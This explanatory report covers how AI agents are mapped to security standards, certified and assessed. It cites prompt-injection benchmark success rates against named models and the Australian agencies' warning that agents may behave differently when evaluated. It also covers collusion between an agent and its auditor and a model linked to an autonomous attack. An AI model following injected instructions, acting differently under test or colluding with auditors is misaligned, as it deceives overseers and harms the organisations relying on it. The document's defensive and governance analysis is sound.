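Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, but participants found at least one working attack in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). Which figure belongs in a mapping depends on how often an attacker can try. A supplier who emails the procurement agent can easily try many times, so the 35% figure is more relevant in that case.

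The figures don't predict how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to cause, information that real attackers often lack. They also spent unequal effort on different models. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that developers need to design defences into the whole system as well as the model.

Repeated prompt injection attempts don't all have the same chance of success. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a Gray Swan benchmark, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rate within a hundred would be 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. The lower observed figure suggests that attacks nearly always fail in some scenarios and succeed quickly in others.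 A company therefore needs to know which kind of scenario its agent resembles.

### What the 2026 results change

Gray Swan has repeated the competition through 2026, most recently in August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Models have improved. In July figures reported by Schneier (2026) in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Schneier thinks prompt injection cannot be prevented in general but sees much progress in specific cases.

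A November study by Google DeepMind, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), shows how much such scores depend on the attacker. It reports that recent Gemini models and some Claude models now fall to fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from the competition. The researchers then tested models in 100 new scenarios against an automated attacker that adjusts its attempts to the defence. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt.

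| Model under attack | Weaker attacker, 150 attempts | Strongest attacker, 150 attempts | Strongest attacker, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |

Gemini 4 Argon scored 100% or 66% on resisting prompt injection, depending on who attacked it and for how long. A mapping that records "resists prompt injection: 100%" without naming the attacker and the number of attempts would mislead readers.

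Kurakin and colleagues tested the models without the defences that Google runs outside them. The attacker's goal was an unrelated and usually harmless action, which a model may resist less firmly than an obviously dangerous one. The researchers recommend several layers of defence because training the model isn't enough.

Many other safeguards have never been tested this way. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies and looked closely at 22 that had published their code, data or attacks. Most of the 22 tested single agents, and few tested defences against adaptive attackers. These results come from a selected set of studies and may not hold for the whole field.

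### Agents that change after the mapping

Because an agent's responses vary, one passed test is weak evidence that it is reliable. Suppose the procurement agent mishandles one invoice in 100. An assessor who tries 20 invoices has a 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, chance of seeing no mistakes. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, the assessor needs about 300 trials without a mistake, and even those are weak evidence of how the agent handles invoices that an attacker has designed.

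This is a reason to rely on fixed rules outside the model for the most dangerous actions and to treat tests of the model's judgement as estimates.

Model updates can invalidate earlier test results. Newer models generally resist attacks better, but not on every measure. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection, but scored between two earlier models on coding and computer-use safety tests. A company that switched to it for its resistance to prompt injection might get worse results on the other tests. Settings also affect results. In the competition study, attacks that had worked on other models succeeded against Kimi K2 30% of the time with its reasoning mode on and 35% with it off.

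The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations. A test mailbox with ten invented suppliers could look artificial enough to make the procurement agent unusually careful. The log would then show how the agent behaves in tests, which may not be how it behaves at work.

More generally, the agencies write that many current evaluation methods are sensitive to small changes in wording, vary by scenario and only partly reflect real conditions. They say the resulting gaps make reliable validation "nearly impossible". They recommend testing agents at several levels of autonomy, with and without other agents present, and repeating the tests throughout development.

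Some old standards handle change badly. The tax standard required a review of access policies every three years or after a "significant change", but it didn't define that term, so a reviewer could call any change insignificant. The retailer Target suffered a large data breach in November 2013, two months after auditors certified that it met PCI DSS. The breach shows that a recent certificate doesn't guarantee security, though the dates don't prove that anything changed in between.

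For an agent, the company can list the events that require it to review a row of the mapping again. When the model version changes, the company has to repeat the hijacking tests, but it can keep the AC-3 test result if the checking service and its rules are the same. When the agent gets a new tool, the company has to review the rows on permissions and suppliers. If another agent starts to rely on this one, the company has to redraw the boundary of the mapping.

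### Failures that arise between components

Every control in a mapping table can work while the system as a whole fails. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes an agent that reads confidential material and later sends a message outside the company. Each action is allowed on its own, but together they leak data. Most permission systems check one request at a time and don't remember earlier ones. Tallam proposes a service that remembers them, but has so far tested only its core, and not with a live agent.

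The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) and its security extension, STPA-Sec, for analysing an agent as a whole. Nancy Leveson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed STPA for safety engineering. A related method, CAST, is used to investigate incidents.

An analyst using STPA starts with the losses the organisation wants to avoid, such as paying for work that never happened. The analyst then draws a diagram of who controls what, including the commands each part gives and the feedback it receives. Next, the analyst asks how each command could lead to a loss, looks for causes and writes rules to prevent them.

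Suppose the company has adopted the 48-hour hold on approved payments, and the finance system pays unless the employee who gets the notice objects. Some months after the mapping, the company lets the procurement agent write the notices because the agent's messages are clearer. The table applies STPA's four standard questions to one command, "suspend the agent".

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
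|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | Staff leave the agent running while it approves false invoices |
| Somebody gives it in the wrong circumstances | Staff suspend the agent while payments are on hold, so the notices never go out |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Staff suspend the agent after the hold has ended |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | Staff restart the agent before they remove a false note from its memory |

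The second row describes a failure that the mapping would miss. On a Friday evening, staff suspend the agent because it is sending duplicate emails. Several payments approved that afternoon are still on hold, and no employee has heard about them. On Sunday the finance system makes the payments because no one has objected.

Each mechanism passed its own test. The switch stopped the agent within minutes, as IR-4 requires in this company's mapping. The hold lasted 48 hours, and an objection stopped a payment. The notices went out whenever the agent was running. The failure comes from a dependency between the switch and the notices that no row of the mapping describes. The company can fix it by stopping the 48-hour clock whenever the agent is suspended, and can then add that rule to the mapping and test it.

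An analyst using STPA who didn't know that the agent now writes the notices would leave that link out of the diagram and miss the failure. STPA also doesn't estimate how likely a failure is or check whether a mechanism works, and the agencies cite no trial of it on an AI agent. It complements a mapping and the tests that support it.

### Does compliance still raise the floor?

Defenders of compliance work can accept all of this and reply that most organisations are far from the point where clever attackers are their main problem, and that requirements make them do basic things they would otherwise neglect. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) describes compliance programmes as a minimum level of security to which organisations add their own measures. New York City's cyber command, whose officials helped check the tax standard, had added a board that reviewed every software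 change and an automatic alert for new devices. These measures removed or reduced several of the standard's weaknesses.

The payment-card research supports the same conclusion. *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (2025) calls the standard well designed and says it helps protect card data, but many organisations don't comply and can keep accepting cards after paying small penalties. This suggests that the minimum level of security would be higher if more organisations met the existing requirements. When the standard's maintainers extended its safeguards to the whole network, they raised the minimum for every company that handles cards.

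These are the judgements of researchers and practitioners. A study would give stronger evidence if it compared breaches at compliant organisations with breaches at similar non-compliant ones, and separated the effect of the standard from the effect of a larger security budget.

Compliance also has drawbacks that can lower security elsewhere. One organisation that worked with Stevens and colleagues assigned 10% of its workforce to compliance alone. The expert on the grid standard had audited some facilities that exceeded the minimum and others that did only what the text required. The expert argued that fining companies for problems they report themselves discourages them from looking.

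For agents, the argument is strongest where a mapping leads a company to remove access, because that protection doesn't depend on how well the model resists attacks. CAISI's malicious task of downloading and running a program from an untrusted address fails if the agent can't run programs. It still fails with a better attack or a weaker model, unless someone later gives the agent permission to run programs.

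## How does a research mapping differ from a formal authorization or certification?

Suppose the company offers its procurement agent to a US federal agency as a cloud service and attaches its mapping. The agency's security staff may find the mapping useful, but the agency can't run the agent until one of its own officials has formally accepted the risk. To advertise a certificate, the company needs an outside body to carry out an assessment and decide to issue one.

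### Attestation, certification and accreditation

ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary for this field, treats conformity assessment as demonstrating that something fulfils specified requirements. An attestation is a statement, based on a decision, that this has been demonstrated. A research mapping can relate the company's checking service to AC-3, but nobody then reviews the evidence and decides whether the service fulfils AC-3.

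The vocabulary also classifies assessments by who performs them. In a first-party assessment, the company tests its own agent. In a second-party assessment, somebody with an interest in using the agent, such as a hospital that plans to buy it, does the testing. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the company and has no interest in using the agent.

Certification is a third-party attestation, so a company can't certify its own agent in this sense. It can issue a declaration, which is a first-party attestation. Accreditation is a third-party attestation about an assessing body, for example that a testing laboratory is competent and impartial.

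Companies and officials often use these terms more loosely. OpenAI writes in *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* that its government versions of ChatGPT have achieved "accreditation", which only an assessing body can hold under ISO/IEC 17000. Whichever word a company uses, readers have to check who made the decision and what it covers.

### How a federal agency authorizes a system

NIST SP 800-37 describes the federal authorization process, called the Risk Management Framework. Unlike the similarly named AI Risk Management Framework, this older framework covers all federal information systems and leads to a formal decision. The table follows the meeting agent through the framework's seven steps at a federal agency.

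| Step | What the agency does |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Assigns roles and finds controls that the agent can share with other systems |
| Categorize | Rates the harm if somebody leaked or altered the calendars and mail, or made them unavailable |
| Select | Starts from the baseline for that rating and adjusts it |
| Implement | Builds the safeguards and records how each one works |
| Assess | Has an assessor check the controls and report the findings |
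| Authorize | Has a senior official accept or reject the remaining risk |
| Monitor | Tracks changes and new weaknesses, and reports them to the official |

The security plan is the document closest to a mapping. It describes the system's boundary, lists the selected controls and explains how the agency implements each one. A research mapping can cover only the controls of interest, but a security plan has to cover every selected control, including those for staff training and locked server rooms. The moderate baseline contains 287 controls and enhancements. Six of the eight in the procurement agent's mapping are among them, so the company would have 281 left to address.

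Assessors follow SP 800-53A, NIST's companion to the catalogue, which gives them three methods. For AC-6, Least Privilege, they could examine the meeting agent's permissions, interview the staff who decided what the agent needs, and test the limits by having the agent request a colleague's calendar. They record each part of the control as "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". NIST lets them choose the depth and coverage of the assessment, but doesn't specify how often to repeat a test on a system whose answers vary.

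Moderate- and high-impact systems need independent assessors. NIST uses "independent" to mean having no conflict of interest regarding the system, and an independent assessor may work for the same agency. An assessment can therefore be independent under the federal rules without being third-party under ISO/IEC 17000.

The agency writes a plan of action and milestones (POA&M) that lists the weaknesses it still has to fix, the people responsible, and target dates. The authorizing official, who must be a government employee, receives the POA&M, the security plan, and the assessment report. The official then either accepts the risk and issues an authorization to operate (ATO), often with conditions, or refuses.

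An official can authorize a system with known weaknesses, so an authorization to operate (ATO) shows that an accountable official accepted the risk for that use. Another agency could review the same evidence and refuse because it plans to let the agent handle more sensitive email.

An ATO may expire on a set date or continue for as long as monitoring gives the authorizing official enough information. A significant change can require a new decision. NIST's examples, from 2018, include a new operating system or application but not a new language model, so the agency has to decide whether a model update counts as significant.

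### FedRAMP in late 2026

An agency that buys a cloud service can't inspect everything the provider runs. FedRAMP lets the provider assemble its security evidence once for many agencies to use. Congress put the programme into law in 2022, and the White House budget office replaced its guidance in July 2024, according to FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules*.

Until this year, a provider that completed the FedRAMP process held a "FedRAMP authorization", which many people mistook for permission to use the service anywhere in government. In January, FedRAMP said that some providers misread it as a government-wide authorization to operate (ATO), and that agency security officials sometimes adopted a service without reviewing the evidence. In May, FedRAMP (2026) changed "authorization" to "certification" throughout its public listings. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* explains that the law already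 defined a FedRAMP authorization as a certification that a service has completed the process.

FedRAMP also replaced the Low, Moderate and High levels with four classes.

| Class | Nearest old level | Intended for |
|---|---|---|
| A | FedRAMP Ready | Newcomers, who can start with existing outside reports on their security |
| B | Low | Providers with some federal experience |
| C | Moderate | Mature providers whose evidence needs to be more detailed |
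| D | High | High-stakes systems |

The classes describe how much information the provider supplies. FedRAMP warns that they do not indicate a product's "security level", so a Class C service isn't necessarily safer than a Class B one.

FedRAMP currently has two kinds of certification. The older, Rev5, relies on SP 800-53 baselines and mainly on a review of documents at one point in time. For the newer, 20x, FedRAMP measures results through "Key Security Indicators" and expects providers to keep validating them. According to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), the programme will stop accepting applications for new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027. Existing ones remain active until at least the end of 2028.

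The Consolidated Rules for 2026 govern both kinds and become mandatory for everyone on 1 January 2027. Several changes affect anyone who maps an agent to FedRAMP. Providers now supply a record of their security decisions instead of a security plan. They also supply a list of accepted weaknesses instead of a POA&M because, according to FedRAMP, providers mostly used the POA&M to tolerate weaknesses for a long time. FedRAMP has also removed most of the values it had set for the blanks in SP 800-53 controls, so two certified providers can now fill in the same control differently.

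A provider can apply through a sponsoring agency or directly to FedRAMP. On the direct route, assessors no longer recommend for or against certification, according to the independent assessment section of FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*. They verify and validate what the provider does, and FedRAMP decides. On the agency route, assessors still make complete recommendations in most cases.

FedRAMP also tells assessors not to enforce "ghost rules", meaning requirements it has not published. This protects providers from arbitrary demands, but an assessor who thinks an agent needs hijacking tests can't require them unless a published rule does.

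Agencies face a similar limit. In draft rules from May, FedRAMP (2026) proposed that an agency must complete its own authorization before using a service and then review every ongoing report from the provider. The agency could ask the provider questions, but it could not add security requirements to a certified service unless its head or a delegate found a demonstrable need. An agency that wanted a provider to run its own prompt-injection tests would probably need such a finding. Because individual agencies can't easily add such requirements, FedRAMP has a strong reason to write requirements for agents itself.

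### Agent products with a FedRAMP certification

Some agent products have already received formal authorization. In June 2025 Salesforce announced a FedRAMP High authorization, the level closest to today's Class D, for Agentforce, its platform for building and running agents. Washington Technology's *Salesforce’s AI agents receive FedRAMP high authorization* (2025) quotes the company as saying that Agentforce meets the High security controls while "continuously learning and adapting". Continuous learning complicates assessment because earlier tests of an agent's behaviour may no longer apply, even though an assessor can still check access controls that stay the same.

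The boundary of OpenAI's certification limits which features government customers can use and how they can use them. The government version of ChatGPT on the web supports only ordinary chat. Agent features, such as automations and the coding agent Codex, work only in a specially configured desktop version. Software must send requests to a separate government address, and web search uses stored pages instead of the live internet. In October, customers who wanted to use Codex from the command line had to install one exact version with an unmodified settings file, according to an earlier edition of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*.

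The claim "ChatGPT is FedRAMP certified" is true only of particular configurations. An employee who runs Codex with a personal account is outside the certified boundary, even though the product has the same name.

The model inside the boundary can also change after certification. In August, OpenAI offered its GPT-5.6 models to government customers through a service that FedRAMP had already certified. One of the models had been involved in an autonomous digital attack a few weeks earlier (Kelley, 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*). The certification concerns the cloud service and the evidence about it, so an agency needs separate evidence to know whether the new model resists hijacking or stays within its instructions.

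OpenAI earned its certification during the pilot phase of 20x. FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* reports that Perplexity, an AI search company, became the first to earn a Class C certification under the final rules, around the start of November 2026. By then, seven services had Class A certifications and nearly 100 products, including some from Anthropic, had begun the process.

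A certification doesn't show how many agencies have accepted the risk. FedRAMP's public listing for OpenAI's service shows one agency authorization. That figure may be too low, because FedRAMP admits that it lacks data on how widely agencies use the pilot products.

### Frameworks and management systems

NIST issues no certificates for the AI Risk Management Framework. The framework prescribes no specific safeguards, so an assessor has no fixed requirements to check against. A training company may certify that someone passed its course on the framework, and a consultancy may award a badge under its own rules. If a vendor describes an agent as "NIST AI RMF certified", the buyer should ask who issued the certificate and what they assessed.

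Organisations can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and corrections through which an organisation manages its AI. A certification body audits the organisation and issues a certificate, normally valid for three years with yearly checks.

The certificate covers the management system within a scope that the organisation chooses. Suppose the company obtains one for "development and operation of procurement software". Its agent could still pay the false invoice for 9,500 dollars. The auditor would check whether the company had assessed that risk, named somebody to handle it and corrected the problem afterwards. The auditor might look at the agent's records, but would not judge whether the agent itself is secure.

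A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) point out in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that the standard regulates these bodies' impartiality, but not whether their tools share weaknesses with the AI they audit or whether someone could have altered the evidence.

Private certificates for agents also exist. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, for example, publishes AIUC-1, a standard for agents that combines audits with technical tests. Such a certificate assesses the product more directly than a management system certificate does. Its value depends on the scheme's published requirements and on who profits when a product passes. The company also offers insurance for agents, which gives it an incentive to make the tests accurate but also to attract more customers.

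### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk AI systems before providers put them on the market. The Act doesn't define "agent". According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), how the Act applies to an agent depends on its field of work, its actions in the outside world and whose rights they affect. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but one that processes invoices generally isn't unless it also judges people's creditworthiness. The procurement agent would therefore probably not need an assessment under the Act, however much money it handled.

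Ghanem and Al-Bander report that an amending law adopted in June 2026 postponed the obligations for the Act's list of high-risk uses, including recruitment, to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices and machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028.

For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own system, prepares the technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. ISO calls this a first-party assessment. An AI recruitment agent could therefore carry the mark without any outsider having tested it. An outside "notified body" helps assess some biometric systems and many products that already need outside approval. Its certificates last up to four or five years, depending on the kind of system.

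A substantial modification requires a new assessment, a rule that is hard to apply to agents because their behaviour can drift as they collect memories and receive new tools. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its provider can't trace this drift. In their view, the provider's first task is to list the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. A careful mapping starts with much the same list.

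European standards bodies are writing "harmonised standards" to turn the Act's general requirements into detailed ones. Once the EU has formally listed such a standard, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. In early 2026 the cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, was still a confidential working draft and had not yet gone to public consultation. The standards bodies hoped to finish by the end of the year.

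The text of prEN 18282 is not yet public, so nobody outside the drafting process could publish a clause-by-clause mapping between it and SP 800-53 or ETSI's EN 304 223. A company with good evidence for AC-3 and AC-6 can expect some of it to be useful in Europe, because both the American controls and the EU AI Act address who or what can reach a system, but no official table shows which European clause each test would support. Until the text is public, any mapping row that cites a clause of prEN 18282 deserves suspicion.

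### The routes compared

| | Research mapping | Agency ATO | FedRAMP certification | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | EU conformity assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whatever the author chooses | One system in one agency's use | One cloud service within a stated boundary | An organisation's management of AI | One high-risk AI system |
| Assessor | Usually the author | Assessor who may work for the agency; independent for moderate and high impact | Independent assessor, then FedRAMP or a sponsoring agency | Certification body | Usually the provider; sometimes a notified body |
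| Evidence | Documents, designs and sometimes tests | Documents, interviews and tests | Certification package and ongoing reports | Audit of records and practice, with interviews | Technical documentation and tests |
| Decision | None | A federal official accepts or rejects the risk | FedRAMP grants or refuses certification | The body grants or refuses a certificate | The provider declares conformity; a notified body may have to issue a certificate |
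| Validity | Until the agent or the document changes; nobody enforces it | Until a set date, or for as long as monitoring supports it | While the provider meets the ongoing rules | Normally three years, with yearly checks | Until a substantial modification; notified-body certificates also expire |
| Liability | The author's general responsibility for published statements | The official answers for accepting the risk | The provider answers for the accuracy of its package | The organisation stays responsible for its AI | The provider, which authorities can fine |

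FedRAMP (2026) states that providers stay accountable for the accuracy and completeness of their package even when they engage a third party. A company that copies a consultant's mapping into its package is therefore responsible for any mistakes in that mapping.

### How independent is the assessor?

ISO/IEC 17000 sorts assessors into three groups by their relationship to the product. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that this is no longer enough, because both the system under audit and the auditor's tools may be AI agents. They propose to grade every audit from 0 to 3 on three questions:

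- **Principal:** who controls and pays the auditor? An agent or its operators reviewing their own work score 0, an outside firm that the audited company pays scores 2, and an auditor that a regulator appoints scores 3.
- **Substrate:** which models, tools and safeguards do the auditor and the audited agent share? An auditing agent with the same model, toolchain and hosting scores 0.
- **Evidence:** who could have altered the records? The agent's own account scores 0, and logs that its provider controls score 1. The top grade requires special hardware or similar technology that would expose even a provider that invented records.

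The overall grade is the lowest of the three, since an attacker needs only one weak point. A regulator-appointed auditor would get an overall grade of 0 if it used the same model as the agent it audited and relied on that agent's reports.

The second question reflects the danger that two copies of one model make the same mistakes. For *n* auditors whose mistakes have a correlation of ρ, the number of effectively independent opinions is:

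n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent auditors never reaches 2, however many auditors the company adds. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to roughly two independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. The judges rated generated text, so the figure is only a rough guide for audits.

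They also calculate how well different audits would find faults that a procurement agent had missed, such as a hidden instruction, a duplicate invoice, an altered log or collusion between the agent and its auditor. The last column of the table gives each audit's result for the fault it handles worst.

| Audit | Principal, substrate, evidence | Grade | Faults found and reported |
|---|---|---|---|
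| Internal team with an agent from the same model family, using the provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Outside firm with the same model family and tamper-evident records | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% |
| Internal team with different technology and the best evidence | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% |
| Outside firm with different technology and the best evidence | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 77.3% |

Ghanem and Al-Bander based these percentages on assumptions and did not measure any real audit. They assume, for instance, that an auditor from the same family shares the cause of 90% of the agent's misses, and that an internal team reports only 60% of what it finds. The sizes changed considerably when they tried other values. With a more cautious assumption about the best substrate grade, the outside firm's figure in the last row falls to 45.8%.

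The ranking in the middle of the table is more interesting than the numbers. An internal team with different technology ranks above an outside firm that uses the agent's own model family. This result follows from the assumptions, but they are plausible. A company that pays for an outside audit should at least ask which model the auditors use.

Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge a flaw in the grades. They suggest a minimum of 2 on every question for high-risk systems, but their own model predicts that the internal team in the third row, which fails that minimum, would find more than an audit that just meets it (51.6% against 45.8%). They therefore treat the minimums as placeholders until someone tests real audits with planted faults.

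The proposal suits formal audits, but its questions also apply to research mappings. Researchers who judge how well their own design matches SP 800-53 score 0 on the first question. FedRAMP assessors, whom the providers hire, would usually score 2. A federal assessor from the same agency as the system might score only 1, although NIST can count that person as independent.

### When a false claim costs money

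In the United States, wrong statements about security controls can lead to large payments. Under the False Claims Act, a company is liable if it knowingly makes a false claim for federal money, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. Courts can award the government three times its losses, and whistleblowers can receive a share. The Justice Department announced these settlements in 2025.

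| Company | Payment | What the government alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Health Net Federal Services, February | $11.3 million | It certified compliance in yearly reports but did not scan for known weaknesses or fix flaws on time |
| MORSECORP, March | $4.6 million | It reported a score of 104 out of 110 on SP 800-171, and a consultant later put the score at −142 |
| Raytheon and Nightwing, May | $8.4 million | Raytheon lacked required controls and a security plan for a system used on 29 defence contracts and subcontracts |
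| Illumina, July | $9.8 million | It told agencies that its gene-sequencing software met standards, including those of NIST and ISO |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation, September | $875,000 | It reported a score of 98 for an environment that matched no system doing the defence work |

Settlements resolve allegations without a court ruling, and companies often deny wrongdoing, though MORSECORP accepted responsibility for the facts in its case. None of these cases concerned an AI agent.

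These cases do show how a compliance statement can be wrong. Georgia Tech's alleged mistake was about the boundary, because its score described something other than the system that held the data. MORSECORP's was partly about timing, because it learned of the lower score in July 2022 and did not correct its report until June 2023. In the Illumina case, the government argued that the claims were false whether or not a breach had occurred. A company that has never had a security incident could still owe money for a statement it couldn't support.

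A mapping in an academic paper is not a claim for payment, but the risk begins when a contractor copies it into a bid or yearly report as a description of its own system. If the company with the procurement agent had done this halfway through its work, it would have listed eight controls when only three were fully in place.

### "Maps to", "aligned with", "compliant with" and "certified"

Marketing pages and papers use these phrases almost interchangeably, but they call for very different evidence.

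| Phrase | What it should mean | What the author should be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| Maps to | The author sees a relation between a control and part of the system | The type of relation and the reason for it |
| Aligned with | The designers used the document as a guide | Which parts they followed and which they left out |
| Compliant with | The system fulfils every applicable requirement within a stated scope | The list of requirements and the result of an assessment for each |
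| Certified | An independent body assessed something and decided to issue a statement | The issuer, the standard, the scope and the dates |

"Maps to" is the weakest phrase and the easiest to justify. The procurement agent's PDF converter installs its own updates, but it still maps to SR-3, the supply-chain control, because SR-3 should govern it.

The phrase "aligned with" has no fixed meaning. It is reasonable to use for a voluntary framework if the author adds detail, such as "We used the Measure function to plan our tests". Without that detail, a reader can't tell how much time the designers spent on the framework.

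"Compliant with SP 800-53" is usually too broad a claim, because organisations select only some of the catalogue's controls. A more exact claim would name the baseline, any adjustments to it and the release of the catalogue. "Compliant" fits the AI Risk Management Framework even less well, because the framework has no criteria that a system could fail.

### Checking two published texts

Speakeasy sells software that manages the connections between AI agents and their tools. Its web page *NIST 800-53 for agentic AI* relates the product to 14 controls in seven families and introduces each product feature as the one "that implements" the corresponding control.

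That wording fits some rows better than others. For AC-3, the product authorizes every tool call that passes through it when the agent acts, which is what the control requires for those calls. For IR-4, Incident Handling, Speakeasy lists ways to cut off a compromised agent and reconstruct what it did. But IR-4 also requires preparation, analysis and recovery in line with the organisation's own incident plan, and no product can supply the people to do that work. "Supports" would be accurate for this row and for SR-6, which requires somebody to review suppliers, while the product only records them and scores their software.

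The text also identifies the catalogue's release only as "Rev. 5" and gives no date or author. Below the mapping, under the heading "Certified and audited", Speakeasy writes that its product "meets the standards it helps you enforce". It doesn't name a certificate, an issuer or a scope there, but refers readers to a separate trust centre for audit reports. NIST has no scheme that certifies products against SP 800-53. If the trust centre holds an ISO 27001 certificate, it covers the company's management of information security and doesn't confirm the mapping's 14 rows. A buyer should ask for the documents before repeating the word "certified".

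The second text, Mostafavi's research survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), states that NIST's Generative AI Profile "mandates" continuous asset discovery, tracking of tool permissions, automated attack tests and measurement of risks before deployment. "Suggests" would be more accurate, because the profile is voluntary and organisations choose the suggested actions that suit them.

The same part of the survey contains other statements that are stronger than their sources:

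- Mostafavi writes that satisfying Manage 2.4 in the AI Risk Management Framework "requires" short-lived permission tokens and isolated environments for running tools. That item concerns ways to override or switch off a system that behaves differently from its intended use. The tokens may be a good idea, but they belong to another subject.
- The survey lists tamper-evident logs among the demands of Article 12 of the EU AI Act. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that the article requires automatic logs without requiring that anyone be able to detect tampering.
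- Agents that execute financial transactions appear in the survey as high-risk under the Act. Nannini and colleagues treat an agent that handles invoices and payments as high-risk only if it also assesses creditworthiness.

Each mistake presents a sensible recommendation as a requirement. Other authors may then cite the survey as evidence of the requirement, and a mapper who trusts them will enter it in a table. The best protection is to check the verb in the original document.

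### A statement that holds up

An accurate mapping needs a short statement at the top. Halfway through its work, the company with the procurement agent could write this one:

> This mapping (version 1.2, 20 November 2026) relates our procurement agent, including its PDF converter, to eight controls in NIST SP 800-53, Release 5.2.0. It does not cover the finance, mail and contract systems or other agents that use this agent's output. The agent's developers wrote the mapping. Three of the eight mechanisms are fully in place. We have tested two, for AC-3 and AC-6, by having the agent attempt 31 actions that it no longer has permission to take, and the systems refused all 31. We have not tested resistance to hidden instructions. No independent assessor has examined the agent, and NIST has not reviewed or endorsed this mapping.

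The sentence about the 31 attempts follows another of Ghanem and Al-Bander's suggestions. They want auditors to state in every important record whether the observation was complete, what it was drawn from and what they left out. Even a tamper-proof record can mislead if it covers only part of the system. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that checked web pages with a tool that stopped at a fixed size, and so produced correct digital fingerprints of incomplete pages.

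A careless buyer may well think less of a company that makes such a statement than of a competitor that writes "NIST-aligned and fully audited". A careful buyer can use the statement to decide what to test next, and can ask the competitor for the same details.

The company also has to update the statement each time it reviews a row after a change to the agent. If the agency later grants an ATO, the company can add the agency's name, the date and the configuration the official approved. The ATO wouldn't certify the eight rows, and another agency would still have to make its own decision.
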